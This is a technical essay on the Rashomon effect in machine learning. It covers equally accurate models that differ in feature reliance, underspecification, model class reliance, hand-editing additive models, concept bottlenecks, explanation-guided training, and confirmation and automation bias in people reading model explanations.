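A model within the tolerance may still be measurably worse. In the example, the model that uses A is better than the one that uses B. With about 170 test cases, the expected difference between their errors is twice its standard error. Telling the A model apart from the equal mix takes about 650 cases. With thousands of cases, an analyst can tell that the A model is more accurate than the B model, so picking the B model because it falls within 10% means knowingly giving up accuracy. That may still be worthwhile.

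*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined 50 models that seemed equally good, but a formal test showed that two were inferior. Neither stood out, so analysts would probably have missed them without the test. Accuracy on the validation data, which analysts use to compare models, also predicted accuracy on the test data poorly. Analysts should therefore test whether a difference in accuracy is real instead of judging by the size of the gap or the ranking.

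Explanations can also differ because some models have learned a pattern imperfectly. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Pan Li (2026) generated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula with four independent features, then trained five types of model, all with low error. The models' Shapley values differed. All five correctly ranked recent credit inquiries first and length of credit history second, but two reversed the other two features. Pan Li concludes that the data alone cannot show which explanation is true. The example doesn't support this conclusion. Because the formula contains no noise, ordinary linear regression would recover it exactly and have no error, so the data identify the right model.

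A more serious problem is that models with equal accuracy on one test set can behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The standard deviation of the classifiers' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs didn't predict which models would do better on the pixelated ones.

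Another of their experiments involved a real choice like the one between A and B. Many genetic variants are so highly correlated that researchers keep only one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure by picking different variants from the clusters, then tested them on British and non-British participants in the UK Biobank. All the models performed similarly on the British test set but varied much more on the non-British one. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so the British results gave little indication of which model to choose for non-British participants.

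### How large these sets are

The number of good models depends heavily on the type of model and the problem. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) measures it by the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models of a given type that fall within the tolerance. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) calculated this ratio for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the models became more complex. The paper also argues that noisy outcomes lead to larger ratios, partly because analysts must use simpler models to avoid overfitting the noise. If the outcome follows a complicated rule without noise, very few models may be good.

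*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how much good models can differ, using credit records from the scoring company FICO. The models predict who will default on a loan. The last three columns show how much each model relies on a feature.

| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of revolving credit in use |
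|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The differences in accuracy are smaller than their margins of error of two to three percentage points. Yet the most important feature in the logistic regression has no effect in the additive model, presumably because other features provide similar information.

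For simple models, software can now list the whole set of equally accurate models. Rudin and colleagues describe a set of 1,365 small decision trees for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, which a user can browse on a screen. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that recovers almost all of such a set with far less time and memory. However, the number of trees overstates the number of explanations, because many differently arranged trees divide the cases into exactly the same groups (Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick, 2025, *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*).

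Nobody can list every equally accurate model for a neural network. Researchers instead retrain the network many times, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the good models they find an "empirical Rashomon set" because it contains only those that the chosen training procedures can reach. The paper also distinguishes between the number of good models, how far their predictions differ, and how far they rely on different features.

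In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Using data on 17,542 releases, they built many models with similar accuracy but different weights. The models agreed about individual inmates much more often than in the theoretical worst case. Singh and Castillo propose giving an inmate the lowest predicted risk when the models disagree. This removes the arbitrariness, but the combined rule will miss at least as many reoffenders as any single model.

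### Knowledge that the data lack

Experts can contribute most when the available data cannot separate the candidates even in principle. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a new epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people at first grows at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Suppose cases are growing by 0.2 a day. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 fit exactly. But in the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 4.5%. More counts from the same early weeks wouldn't help, while a doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious could settle the question.

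D'Amour and colleagues retrained a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, producing 15 versions with similar accuracy. Most patients have a routine blood test in the morning, while patients who need closer monitoring have extra tests at other times. The timing therefore helps predict kidney injury, but it also reflects staffing and ward routines, which vary between hospitals. When the team shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests unrelated to the diagnosis, accuracy fell and the models diverged. Two versions that differed only in their random seed responded very differently.

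A clinician could reasonably ask for a model that ignores the time of day, because ward routines change. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time was just as accurate on ordinary test data. The proposal is strongest in cases like this, where the expert has a reason for the request and following it does not measurably reduce accuracy.

Choosing among equally accurate models can't resolve every conflict between experts and data. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the most accurate model on the available data has to include a misleading pattern, and they cite the pneumonia study as an example of the second. If removing the asthma pattern lowers a model's accuracy by more than the tolerance, no model in the Rashomon set will satisfy the doctors. They would have to argue for accepting lower accuracy on the hospital's records, on the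 grounds that those records don't represent patients at home.

The choice also need not depend on expert judgment if someone can collect better data. Nguyen and colleagues use disagreement within the Rashomon set to decide which cases to label next, which improved accuracy by up to 20% on five datasets. The same idea works for the two correlated features. If an analyst finds a setting where A and B are uncorrelated but y still equals A plus noise, the B model's squared error rises to 2.90 while the A model's stays at 1.00. About 16 cases then distinguish the models as clearly as 170 did before. An expert who knows where two features are uncorrelated can therefore help more by suggesting where to collect data than by choosing a model.

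### Preferences and flattering explanations

Several of the wishes in the nanoparticle study are preferences rather than knowledge. The belief that structure is essential is a claim about particles that an experiment could refute, whereas the manufacturer's hope of saving money is a preference. That hope is a good reason to choose a model that needs only cheap measurements if the model's only use is prediction, but it isn't evidence that the features measured control the outcome.

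The difference matters when somebody acts on the explanation. Suppose B is cheap to adjust and A is expensive. A manufacturer who picks the B model because its explanation is convenient will spend money changing B. Since y depends on A, this won't affect y unless it also changes A.

Knowledge and preference can also be hard to separate. Singh and Castillo forced their scoring systems to match the expectations of prison staff, so that signs of rehabilitation could never raise an inmate's risk score. Staff may believe that rehabilitation reduces reoffending, but a prison also has reason to want this rule because inmates could otherwise be penalized for taking part in rehabilitation. The models were more accurate than the existing tool, but they were trained on 17 times as much data, so their accuracy doesn't show that the staff's expectations were correct.

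This freedom also lets people choose a model whose explanation makes them look good. A lender that didn't want to admit relying on recent credit inquiries could use the boosted trees, where scrambling that feature raises the error by only 1%. If it would rather not admit relying on how much credit its applicants use, it could switch to the additive model. Either explanation would be faithful to the model in use, so a test of faithfulness wouldn't reveal that the lender had chosen the model for its explanation. Scientists can do the same unintentionally, by searching until they find a model that matches their theory and then citing the match as support.

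Rudin and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model because they notice flaws in it. They also argue that describing every requirement to an optimisation program beforehand is slow and frustrating. With the whole set of equally accurate models available, a user can look for one that meets the requirements. A regulator could also search the set to check a company's claim that no fairer model is equally accurate. These are real advantages when choosing a model, but they don't help determine whether the expert is right.

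### Reporting the whole range

Anyone who chooses one model from the set can guard against selective explanations by also reporting how much reliance on each feature varies across the set. Fisher and colleagues call the lowest and highest reliance across the set the model class reliance. If the highest value is close to 1, no good model of that type relies much on the feature, while a lowest value well above 1 means that they all do.

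In the example with A and B, an expert who knows that neither feature can lower y can exclude models such as 2A − B. The table gives the range of reliance over the remaining linear models.

| Tolerance | Reliance on A | Reliance on B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| 10% | 1.0 to 3.4 | 1.0 to 2.7 |

At 5%, every model needs A and some don't need B. At 10%, some good models can do without either one. Without the expert's restriction, the upper limit for A at 10% would be 8.1. The expert has narrowed the range by ruling out models for a stated reason, and readers can still see how wide the remaining range is.

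Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The company keeps the formula secret, so they fitted their own flexible models to the scores it gave 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Across all models within about 10% of the reference error, scrambling race and sex multiplied the error by between 1.00 and 1.56. Scrambling age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony multiplied it by between 1.77 and 3.61. Every good model of this type therefore relied more on the second group of features than on race and sex. The ranges widen to 1.00–1.73 and 1.62–3.96 when sampling error is taken into account, and they then overlap slightly.

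Extending this conclusion to COMPAS requires assuming that at least one of the fitted models relies on these features to the same degree as COMPAS. Even if COMPAS relied little on race, it could still be unfair, because prior convictions can reflect unequal policing.

A wide range may only mean that two features carry the same information. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, which scrambles a feature only among cases that match on all the others. In the example, swapping values of B between cases with the same A leaves every model's error unchanged, because B contains no information about y beyond what A provides. Swapping values of A between cases with the same B raises the A model's error by about 20%. The measure thus identifies A as the more informative feature, which ordinary reliance at a tolerance of 10% could not do. But exact matches are rare when features are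 continuous or numerous, so analysts then have to make further assumptions to estimate the measure.

The range also depends on finding the extreme models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that find them without listing every model. Fisher and colleagues left the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. Retraining a network 50 times gives a range, but D'Amour and colleagues warn that varying only the random seed underestimates how much good models can differ. A feature that looks necessary in all 50 networks might be unnecessary in another equally accurate network.

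## Training or editing a model to follow expert knowledge

If every accurate model relies on a pattern that the experts reject, as happened with the asthma rule, the experts can change the model instead of choosing another. They can add a constraint that makes the pattern impossible, or a penalty during training that discourages it without ruling it out. If the model is readable, an expert can also let it learn the pattern and then edit the pattern by hand.

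### Constraints that a model cannot break

A monotonic constraint prevents a feature's curve from changing direction. Isotonic regression can impose this constraint on a finished curve by finding the closest curve that never reverses. Suppose four neighbouring temperature ranges have risk scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and contain 100, 50, 150 and 80 patients. If the scores must rise, the second and third are in the wrong order. The method replaces both with their average, weighted by number of patients, (50 × 0.5 + 150 × 0.3) / 200 = 0.35, and leaves the other two unchanged.

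A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its size, so a flat line satisfies it. If doctors required that asthma never lower the risk score, isotonic regression would give asthmatics and other patients the same score, which amounts to deleting the asthma term.

Experts can build a physical law into a model's formula. Suppose a network predicts how much of three products will come from 100 kg of ingredients. It can be designed to output three positive shares that add up to 1, which are then multiplied by 100 kg. Every prediction will then conserve mass, even under conditions that the training data never covered, but the split between the products can still be wrong. And if 5 kg of gas escapes from the vessel unmeasured, the predictions for the three products will total 5 kg too much, because the experts applied the law without counting the gas.

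People also constrain models for reasons unrelated to whether the patterns are true. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, interviewed seven data scientists who build additive models. Two of the four who worked in finance had to remove counterintuitive patterns because lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and those patterns would make the explanations seem strange. Another said that forcing curves to be monotonic had made models more accurate once they were in use, as one would expect if the curves' changes in direction were noise.

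### Redrawing a finished model

The same paper describes GAM Changer, a program that lets experts edit the curves of an additive model on screen. They can flatten part of a curve, make it monotonic, draw a straight line between two points or delete an effect. The program shows how each edit changes accuracy and which patients it affects. It also keeps a record of the edits so that users can undo them.

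A physician on the team used GAM Changer to edit a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on the records of 26,564 children. Its predicted risk dipped for body temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked before treating for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't underestimate how sick these children were.

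Another edit reflected values more than medical knowledge. Predicted risk fell when blood pressure was far below normal, where many readings are probably errors. The physician raised the score anyway, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that false alarms are the greater danger in prostate cancer screening, so a physician might make the opposite edit to a similar curve there.

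The team also edited the pneumonia model. Its risk score dropped after age 100 to roughly the level of patients 30 years younger, so the team raised it to match the score of patients slightly under 100. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28 and added two false alarms, reducing accuracy by only 0.0004. This small loss does not show that the edit was correct, because the records cover only people who received hospital care.

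Experts can also disagree about an edit. In a practice model of loan repayment, applicants with almost no debt scored slightly worse than those with a little more. Five of the seven data scientists thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five still removed the pattern, one because they wanted a monotonic curve and the other because they didn't want to punish people for having no debt. One participant warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

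In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana recommends keeping a suspect feature in during training, to "let model become as biased as it can be", and then editing or deleting its term. If the feature is removed before training, other features can absorb its effect.

Suppose a linear model gives asthma −0.3 points and an inhaler prescription 0. In the records, 80% of patients with an inhaler have asthma, compared with 5% of the others. If the analyst removes asthma and trains again, the inhaler term becomes

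−0.3 × (0.80 − 0.05) = −0.225

The model would still underestimate most asthmatics' risk, and it would no longer have an asthma term in which people could see the problem. If the analyst instead trains with both features and then sets the asthma term to zero, the inhaler term stays at 0, so the pattern is gone.

This works less well if training has split the effect between related features. If the model gives asthma −0.2 points and inhalers −0.1, deleting the asthma term would leave a third of the problem, so the expert has to check related features too. GAM Changer helps by listing the features on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else. For the edit to ages over 100, sex was high on the list because most of those patients were women.

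People can edit a model by hand only if they can read its terms. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the program, reports that boosted trees and a random forest had learned the same drop after age 100, but that it was harder to detect in those models.

### Routing predictions through concepts

Images usually require a neural network, which has no curves to redraw. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) divides the network into two parts. The first predicts concepts that experts have named, such as whether a knee has bone spurs, and the second uses only those concepts to predict the answer, such as a severity grade. If a doctor sees that the first part has wrongly predicted a bone spur, they can correct it, and the second part then recalculates the grade. On knee X-rays and photographs of birds, these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

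In principle, the answer can then depend only on what the experts named. In practice, other information leaks through, because the first part usually passes on probabilities. Suppose it gives a bone spur a probability of 0.97 in severely damaged knees and 0.91 in mildly damaged ones. A doctor reads both numbers as "spur present", while the second part can use the difference to recover the severity. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as

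leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c is the concepts as yes-or-no values, ĉ is the probabilities, and H is the remaining uncertainty about y, in bits. If half of the knees with a spur are severe and half are mild, knowing only that a knee has a spur leaves one bit of uncertainty about severity. The two probabilities remove all of it, so the leakage for these knees is one bit.

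*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that leakage occurred even with random concepts that had nothing to do with the answer, and that it grew with the number of concepts. Each probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so several together locate the image like map coordinates. The second part of the model can then learn which locations go with which answers, whatever the concepts are called. A scanner label could influence the grade in this way even though the doctor sees only a list of medical signs.

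Rounding each probability to yes or no stops the leak, as long as the designers train the two parts separately. None of the three milder remedies in *Promises and Pitfalls* stopped it completely. But rounding also discards everything the experts didn't name. The network that predicted knee pain used a signal in X-rays beyond the features radiologists had recorded, and a strict bottleneck built from those features would have blocked that signal.

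A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no leakage predicted the answer from the image instead.

The experts' influence also depends on how much weight training gives to errors in the concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) calls this weight λ (lambda). The larger it is, the more strictly the network has to follow the experts' definitions. The researchers used 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds, and said that the results depend heavily on this choice.

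### Penalising explanations that experts reject

Explanation-guided learning applies a similar weight to the explanation itself. An expert marks the right evidence in the training examples, and the training procedure then minimises

total loss = prediction error + λ × disagreement with the expert rationale

When λ is zero, the model learns only from the data. As λ grows, the model follows the expert's knowledge more closely, even when this makes it less accurate on the training data.

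The trade-off can be calculated exactly for a linear model. In the earlier example, an outcome equals x + r + noise (each with a variance of 1), and experts distrust r because its link to the outcome may not last. The model predicts w₁x + w₂r, so w₂ measures its reliance on r, and the penalty is λw₂². The value of w₂ that minimizes the average squared error plus the penalty is 1/(1 + λ). This is a weighted average of the value that best fits the data, 1, and the value the experts prefer, 0, with weights of 1 and λ. It has the same form as Bayesian averaging, except that more data of the same kind don't reduce the weight on the experts' value. The table shows the average squared error when the link between r and the outcome stays the same, disappears or reverses.

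| λ | Expert's weight | w₂ | Link unchanged | Link gone | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.06 | 2.56 |
| Very large | 100% | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Analysts normally choose settings like λ by testing accuracy on held-out data from the same source. Doing that here would always give λ = 0, because the link still holds in those data.

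Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, faced this problem when they introduced a penalty of this kind for neural networks. Their measure of reliance was the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Experts mark the irrelevant inputs, and the penalty is

Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk )²

where A_nd is 1 if input d is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of answer k. They chose a penalty over deleting the marked inputs because human markings may be imprecise. To set λ, they recommend raising it until the two parts of the loss are about equal. This keeps either part from overwhelming the other, but it doesn't take into account how likely the expert is to be right.

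Their main test used handwritten digits. The team added a small grey square to a corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade revealed the digit, while in the test images it was random. A network that scored 96% on ordinary digits scored 55% on these. When the team marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the ordinary level. This shows that the penalty can work, but the conditions were ideal because the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew exactly which pixels to mark.

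Results on real X-rays were more mixed. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) used training data in which most pneumonia cases came from one X-ray view, then reversed the arrangement for the test. An ordinary network learned to rely on the view and had a test AUC of 0.20, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best method raised this to 0.68 by penalising differences between the network's internal response to a whole image and its response to a copy with the pixels outside the marked region shuffled. Yet the network's explanations looked slightly worse, as the overlap between its heat maps and the marked regions fell from 0.05 to 0.02.

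### What VisFIS added

Better results after guidance don't prove that the guidance was responsible. Research on models that answer questions about images had found that earlier methods helped just as much with random regions as with the ones people had marked. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) therefore also tested their own method with random regions. The method adds four objectives to the usual prediction error.

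| Objective | What it rewards | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The right answer from the marked region alone | Prediction error on x_e |
| Uncertainty | No confident answer when the region is hidden | Distance of the prediction on x_u from equal probabilities |
| Invariance | No attribution outside the region | Total of ξ outside E |
| Alignment | A heat map that matches the region | 1 − cosine similarity of ξ and E |

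E is the marked region, x_e is the image with everything else hidden, x_u is the image with the region hidden, and ξ is the model's heat map. Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the images used to train the model, while Invariance and Alignment change only what its explanation should look like.

On computer-generated pictures of simple objects, the four objectives together raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8% when the mix of questions differed from that in training. When random regions replaced the marked ones, accuracy fell to 33.3%, so the choice of regions mattered. But training on random parts of the images, without any marked regions, reached 39.1%, so about a third of the improvement did not require anyone to mark where to look.

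Ying and colleagues also examined when agreement with people was related to accuracy. Among predictions with highly faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation closely matched the marked region, and about 12.5% of the time when it matched least. When the explanation was unfaithful, agreement had almost no relation to accuracy. A training method that increases agreement should therefore help only if the explanations remain faithful to the model.

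### The 2026 test of explanations and behaviour

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the four objectives separately. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. The expert rationale was the exact outline of the garment. They then planted one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the upper-left corner, like a marker on a medical image
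- a type of background that tended to accompany a type of garment
- a tint over the whole image, like the difference between two scanners.

The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test it matched in only 10% of images, the rate expected by chance with ten types of garment. The team also trained networks on images with no shortcut.

Training on the garment alone (Sufficiency) worked best, raising accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. It also made the networks rely more on the garment, which the team checked by testing them on the garment without the shortcut and on the shortcut without the garment. The benefit was clearest for squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the garment, because hiding everything outside the garment's outline removes both. It was weaker for the tint, which also covers the garment.

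Invariance and Alignment increased the share of the heat map inside the garment by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The maps improved most for methods based on gradients, the kind used in training. The improvement was weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and a method that hides parts of the image. If the networks had fully changed the evidence they used, all of these methods should have reflected the change.

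These accuracy gains would probably be smaller in practice. For each setting, the team chose the λ that gave the highest accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer worked, and a hospital with an unknown shortcut would have no such images. The benchmark is also artificial, and the team did not tune λ jointly for the four combined objectives. Neither limitation explains why the heat maps improved so much more than the accuracy.

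### How an explanation can improve more than behaviour

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas a shortcut usually involves a large one, such as whether a square is present at all. Suppose a network contains the curve

contribution = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − 0.5)))

where s is 0 without the square and 1 with it. A larger k makes the curve steeper in the middle and flatter at the ends.

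| k | Gradient when the square is present | Effect of removing the square |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

Penalising the gradient during training can raise k from 4 to 20. The explanation will then show almost no reliance on the square, even though the network relies on it more than before.

Rescaling the heat map gives the network another way to lower the penalty without responding less to the square. Dembinsky and colleagues rescaled each heat map so that its values added up to 1 before applying the penalty. Suppose the square and the garment each have a total gradient of 5, so half of the map is on the garment. If the garment's total rises to 15, its share becomes 75%, even though the network responds to the square exactly as before. The extra response to the garment may not improve the answer, because the effects of neighbouring pixels can cancel out.

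Dembinsky and colleagues describe their result as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise it. Agreement with experts may be a less useful sign of good evidence in a model that has been rewarded for agreeing than in an ordinary model. In one setting with a strong square shortcut, the combined objectives raised accuracy, reliance on the garment and agreement with the outline, but the heat maps became worse at predicting which pixels would change the network's answer. The team interprets this to mean that the explanations had moved further towards the garment than the network had.

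Sufficiency is harder to satisfy by only appearing to ignore the square. If the square is missing from a training image, the network cannot rely on it and has to use the garment instead. The most effective objective in the study therefore used the expert's knowledge without using an explanation.

### Crack tips and a target from physics

Guiding the explanation can still work when the target has a strong basis. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a growing crack in aluminium from measurements of how the surface had moved. An ordinary network relied mainly on the path behind the tip, where the measurements often contain errors. The team used an equation from fracture mechanics to calculate the stress field around the crack tip in each sample, then trained the networks to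 concentrate on areas of high stress.

The team compared two versions of this target with two deliberately misleading ones that directed the networks to the corners of the image, training ten networks of each kind. It measured reliability on a different specimen under different loads, as the share of images in which a network marked exactly one connected area as the tip.

| Target for the explanation | Prediction error on familiar data | Reliability on the new specimen |
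|---|---|---|
| High-stress area, all or nothing | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| High-stress area, graded | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Two corners, graded | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The all-or-nothing target did best on both measures. Both physical targets made the explanations more faithful in deletion tests, while the misleading targets made them less faithful. In this case, the networks do seem to have changed the evidence they used.

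But the graded target came from the same equation and had the lowest reliability of all, so correct physics was not enough. How the team turned the physics into a target mattered as much. Some of the benefit on familiar data may also have come from steering networks away from the faulty measurements, since even the single-corner target reduced the error slightly. Reliability is also a limited measure, because a network can mark one neat area in the wrong place. Talies and colleagues acknowledge that problems that suit the method are hard to find, partly because few fields have a way to calculate a meaningful target for every example.

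### When the expert is wrong

A penalty pushes a model to follow a rationale whether the rationale is right or wrong. In the VisFIS experiments, random regions, an extreme case, lowered accuracy on both familiar and shifted questions. Consistent errors may be worse than random ones, because the model can learn them. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) simulated this with a reference that was always wrong about three of eight types of difficult decision. A model trained directly on the reference reached only 12.8% accuracy on hard problems. Accuracy reached 99.5% in another version, which used guidance only when it led to a correct answer and improved on the model's own attempts.

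That check requires answers that don't depend on the expert, which the asthma dispute lacked.

Written rationales can fail in another way. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) trained a model to recognise harmful combinations of images and text. Training on the correct labels gave an F1 score of 88.4. When the model was also trained to write reasons, using machine-generated examples, the score fell to 78.4. The researchers concluded that the model had learned a template for writing reasons, not how the evidence leads to the answer.

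Training a model to focus on the words people consider important does not consistently help. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four language models on six sets of texts to focus on rationales, the words people had marked as supporting the right answer. This helped one model, BERT, with unfamiliar topics, but the results varied by task and model. Rationales that were enough on their own to support the right answer were not reliably more useful for training.

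### The cost when there is no shortcut

Guidance can also harm a model that has no fault to correct, even when the expert's markings are reasonable. Viviano and colleagues trained each type of network twice, with and without a planted shortcut. For enlarged hearts, the shortcut was the archive that supplied the X-ray, and the marked region was a circle that left out the edges. For pneumonia, the shortcut was the X-ray view, and experts had drawn boxes around the disease. The table gives AUCs on test images.

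| Training method | Heart, shortcut | Heart, no shortcut | Pneumonia, shortcut | Pneumonia, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Shuffle pixels outside the region | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Match responses to whole and shuffled images | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| GradMask (penalises gradients outside the region) | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

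The method that helped most against the pneumonia shortcut lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60 when there was no shortcut. Shuffling the pixels outside the boxes left the network no better than guessing. The surroundings presumably contain useful information, such as what the patient's healthy lung looks like, or the boxes may be too tight. The gradient penalties did little harm when there was no shortcut, but Ross and colleagues' version barely helped against the shortcut.

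Dembinsky and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Guidance did not noticeably improve performance on images without a shortcut, and several of the gains against strong shortcuts came with lower accuracy on images where the shortcut still worked. That loss is not necessarily a fault, because a model that stops using a shortcut must lose the accuracy the shortcut provided. But a model also loses accuracy on familiar data when a mistaken expert makes it ignore good evidence.

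To tell the two apart, the analyst needs cases where the suspected link doesn't hold, such as images from another hospital or images altered to break it. If guidance improves accuracy on those cases, the loss on familiar data may be worth accepting. If accuracy falls on both the new cases and the familiar data, the expert's rationale or the way the training used it is probably wrong. Without such cases, the analyst must choose λ, and so decide how far to trust the expert, without evidence on the disputed point.

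## How people respond to explanations that contradict what they know

Expert review depends on the reviewer noticing that an explanation conflicts with what they know, then deciding which is wrong. Experiments on how people use explanations have found two common errors.

An explanation is counterintuitive if it contradicts something the reader already believes. Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and discount evidence that doesn't. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, is the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong. Neither tendency depends on whether the explanation is correct. Both favour accepting an explanation that fits the reader's beliefs. If the explanation is counterintuitive, confirmation bias favours dismissing it, while over-reliance favours accepting it.

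A doctor prone to confirmation bias would have dismissed the asthma rule as nonsense without asking why the pattern was in the records, while a doctor who relied too much on the model would have sent patients with asthma home.

An experiment can distinguish good judgement from a habit of ignoring or obeying the system only if the system is right in some cases and wrong in others. If it is always wrong, people who ignore it regardless appear to have good judgement, as do people who always obey it when it is always right.

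### Explanations that strengthen existing beliefs

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied how explanations change people's beliefs about which features matter. In one experiment, members of the public played an investment game with borrowers described by ten characteristics. In the other, property professionals estimated the listing prices of real German apartments. Participants worked unaided, with a model's predictions, or with both predictions and explanations. The explanations came from LIME, according to the 2021 version of *Expl(AI)ned*.

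To measure the change in the investment game, Bauer and colleagues had each investor judge ten borrowers, then 20 others for whom some groups had the model's help, then the original ten again (described in an appendix). The team could therefore compare how the same person weighed the same information before and after the middle stage.

People who saw explanations shifted their attention towards the features that the explanations emphasised, and revised their beliefs about which features were relevant. But they revised those beliefs unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias, so misconceptions could persist and even grow.

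Giving less weight to contradictory explanations could strengthen a mistaken belief. In an invented example, an estate agent wrongly believes that a balcony adds a lot to an apartment's price. Of 20 explanations, ten support this belief and ten contradict it, which should leave the belief roughly unchanged. If the agent gives the contradictory ones only a quarter of the weight, the evidence counts as ten points for the belief and 2.5 against, and the agent becomes more convinced.

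Explanations can also affect how confident people feel. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a field experiment in a public employment agency, where counsellors saw a model's assessment of a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment and could keep or override it. One group also saw SHAP values. The researchers expected counsellors to feel more confident when the explanation overlapped with their own view of the causes. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) cites the result as evidence of confirmation bias. The overlap doesn't make the forecast more accurate, so the extra confidence may be misplaced.

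Both errors can appear in the same group of people. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), Wysocki, Davies and colleagues asked 23 health professionals whether to admit invented cancer patients who had COVID-19. Participants saw only a model's risk score for five patients, and the score with SHAP values and a plot of earlier patients for five others. The team reports that explanations reduced automation bias, but that a significant number of participants showed confirmation bias and relied on the model more.

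In each half of the study, the model wrongly recommended sending one patient home because it assessed only the severity of COVID-19, not emergencies caused by cancer treatment. The SHAP values could not reveal this fault directly, since they cover only the features a model has, so a doctor had to notice that something was missing. Because each half included one such patient and the explanations always came in the second half, the study can't reliably show whether explanations helped people catch the error.

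### Clinicians and a biased model

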